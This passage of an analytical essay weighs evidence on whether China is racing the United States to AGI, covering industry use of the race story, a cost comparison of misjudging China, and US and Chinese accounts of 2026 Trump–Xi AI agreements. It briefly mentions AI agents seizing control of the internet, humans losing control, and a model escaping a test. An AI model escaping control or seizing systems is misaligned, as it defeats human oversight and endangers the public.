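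However, the commission only advises Congress. A Chinese analyst who read its report as government policy would make the same mistake as an American who took a professor's column in *People's Daily* for a Politburo decision. The mistake would be understandable, since the report is an official publication and openly calls for racing to AGI. Chinese official texts contain nothing as explicit.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project also fits in a way the commission probably did not intend. The United States started that project because it feared a German bomb, but Germany was making little effort to build one.

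In 2017 Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had already made a stronger claim about China to American intelligence officials, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. He told them that a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way and that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, and nine years on there is still no public sign of the project.

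### Did Western companies invent the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks stories like Altman's fit a pattern. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argued that there is little evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach AGI first, and that the story of such a race could be self-fulfilling. A follow-up, *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu and colleagues, April 2026), examines how technology companies have used the story. One of his co-authors wrote the Transformer article, which draws heavily on that research and gives many examples.

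- **Regulation.** In 2024 a campaign website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
- **Subsidies and legal changes.** OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on Trump's AI Action Plan, and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.
- **Contracts.** Scale AI and Palantir told officials that America had to outdo China in military AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts in the same period.
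- **Investment.** After warning in *Situational Awareness* that the free world's survival was at stake, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

The examples show that these companies and investors had something to gain, but they are weaker evidence that the China argument changed what governments did. California's governor vetoed the safety bill, but his stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost. The China argument might still have influenced him, but the lobbying alone doesn't show whether it did.

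A claim about China can be true even if the person making it has a motive to exaggerate, and the article accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere. The companies also disagree about policy. Anthropic favours strict chip controls, while Nvidia calls them misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology. Both say their policy would help America beat China. Companies seem to have had more influence over how officials respond to the race than over whether officials believe in it. The story of a race also came partly from China, whose plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 first alarmed Washington.

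People who find Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument complacent make three main replies. One is that some Chinese companies plainly want AGI. Transformer answers that these companies spend far less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But a company with less money can be just as ambitious. The reply therefore refutes the claim that nobody in China is pursuing AGI, but it doesn't show that the leadership is pursuing it.

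Another reply is that the armed forces would hide an AGI project, but Transformer points out that the Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, a step Transformer considers necessary for any serious state effort. That makes a very large secret project unlikely. A small one could exist, but with so few chips it would have trouble getting ahead of American companies unless it found a much more efficient method.

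The reply I would expect to persuade most defence planners is that intentions hardly matter.

A government that is content with diffusion today can change its mind, or take over a company's best model once it exists. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger to the United States and the world. That could be true even if Xi Jinping had never thought about AGI. This argument holds even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about everything else. It supports watching Chinese capabilities and staying ahead of them, but it doesn't justify claiming that China is racing when the evidence is thin, or skipping safety tests.

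### What each mistake would cost

Suppose Washington has to decide whether to act as though China were racing to AGI. Let p be the chance that it is. Let O be the extra cost of racing when China is not, and U the extra cost of holding back when China is. Racing is the better choice only if

p × U > (1 − p) × O.

In the worked example that combined the evidence, the final probability of Race was 12.5 per cent. At that probability, U would have to be more than seven times O to justify racing. Someone who puts p at 50 per cent would race whenever U was larger than O.

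People who agree about p can still disagree about the costs. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of racing: the other side might win, the race might lead to war, and humans might lose control of the result. The third danger raises O, because a needless race would risk disaster. It also lowers U, because racing would be dangerous even if China were racing too. Someone who expects the first AGI to bring permanent dominance would put U much higher.

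Underestimating China could waste American leverage or leave the United States open to surprise. If American officials wrongly thought that Beijing had little interest in frontier AI, they might sell it advanced chips without asking for anything in return, and they could not get the chips back. R1 was a mild surprise. It cost investors a great deal of money, but American companies still had time to respond. If recursive self-improvement makes small leads grow quickly, the next surprise might leave them much less time.

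Overestimating China is harder to notice, because China's response can look like confirmation. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a guest essay in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, the sociologist Edemilson Paraná argues that American restrictions encourage Chinese self-reliance, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs more restrictions, without either side wanting to escalate. This argument suits a Chinese state magazine, but the reasoning is the same as in any security dilemma, and Paraná accepts that the rivalry is real.

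There is a little direct evidence of the effect. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand, but few outsiders get to hear such remarks.

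Some precautions make sense whether or not China is racing for dominance in AI. Protecting American models from theft and watching for very large Chinese computing clusters would help if China is racing, and would not threaten it otherwise. Public talk of a race for dominance, however, does nothing to slow China down, and may start a race if China is not already in one.

Beijing faces the same choice about Washington. If Chinese officials treat every American safety proposal as a trick, they may turn down an agreement that would make China safer. If they are too trusting, they could accept limits that keep China permanently behind the United States, as Soviet leaders feared the Baruch Plan would do to their country.

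### September 2026: a call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published a long essay arguing for a global slowdown in AI development. He warned that without one, large groups of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months. He said the slowdown would need China's cooperation, and he also called for continued limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

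The Chinese reaction was hostile, as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked about the essay on 14 September, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

Guo's response is weak evidence that China will not slow down, though many Americans could take it as proof. He was responding to a proposal that combined a joint slowdown with chip restrictions aimed at China, and a government that would welcome the slowdown might still object to the combination. The proposal also came from a company executive, not the US government, and Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown the day before, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Castillo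 and Chan that an obvious question from Beijing's perspective was what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power.

A few hours before he met Xi at the White House on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his new name for AI, exactly where it was, and added, "That is China's position also" (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Later that day, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump may have learned something about Xi's position from preparatory talks, or may have assumed that Xi agreed with him. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since Xi could want human control and still oppose any limit on Chinese companies.

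### Two accounts of the same meetings

After the September visit, both governments said they would hold a dialogue on AI in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese statement was only a page long but included both points, which Hong Kong China News Agency lists among the eight outcomes that Beijing announced.

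The two governments gave different accounts of the new terminology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". When reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about it, a spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of term, and that the parties could seek consensus as the technology developed (Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026)). The spokesperson thus implied that the two sides had not yet agreed, but neither adopted Trump's term nor openly contradicted him.

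Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the new dialogue should help to prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up joint safety rules for AI, according to a Chinese version of his remarks published by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

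Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither agreement. Its only sentence on AI risk reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | Agreed | Agreed |
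| The term "super intelligence", September | Both leaders will use it | China respects the American choice |
| Humans in military AI decisions, November | Agreed | Xi says AI must stay under human control; no mention of the military |
| Joint safety rules, November | Agreed | Xi calls for communication and coordination; no mention of rules |

China's silence about the rules is some evidence that Xi did not agree to them, because Beijing had been willing to list its AI agreements in September. Suppose an American analyst began with even odds that Xi had agreed to draw up specific rules, and thought there was a 20 per cent chance that Xinhua would not mention them if he had and a 90 per cent chance if he had not. The probability of an agreement would fall from 50 to 18 per cent. But the September list covered a whole state visit, while Xinhua's November article was a quick report of one meeting.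 If the analyst therefore raises the chance that Xinhua would leave out a real agreement from 20 to 50 per cent, the probability of an agreement becomes 36 per cent. Either way, the most likely explanation is that Xi said something general about safety and Trump described it as a deal.

### What each side could learn from the autumn

An American analyst could learn most from the wording that stayed the same. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control in September and again in November, and in Xinhua's November account he still says "artificial intelligence" while Trump says "super intelligence". The Chinese side seems to have decided what it was willing to say and kept to it. That makes the phrase about human control a reliable guide to Beijing's public position, but it commits Beijing to very little, since hardly any government would argue for losing control of AI. The military understanding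 also commits Beijing to very little. Neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

A Chinese analyst would face a different problem, because American statements kept changing. In September Trump wanted no new guardrails. On 19 November he was still rejecting global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and a day later he announced joint rules with China. He may prefer a bargain with one rival to a worldwide system, which would make the two positions consistent, or he may not have meant much by "rules". A Chinese official would be wise to wait for a text before concluding that American policy had changed.

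The same official would also have noticed that Washington announced new chip restrictions three days before the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts worry such restrictions could strain improving relations. A Chinese reader may take the restrictions as a sign that the American interest in safety is a cover for containment, as Global Times said of Amodei. But a government that sincerely feared both an AI accident and a Chinese lead would also impose them. Bessent's remarks and Amodei's essay both fit that second explanation fairly well.

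Both governments could learn more from the incident channel than from anything their leaders said in Shenzhen. If a Chinese company's model escaped from a test and Beijing told Washington before anyone else found out, the report would be a credible signal because Beijing would be giving up secrecy and some prestige to make it. Beijing could learn just as much from an American report about an American company.
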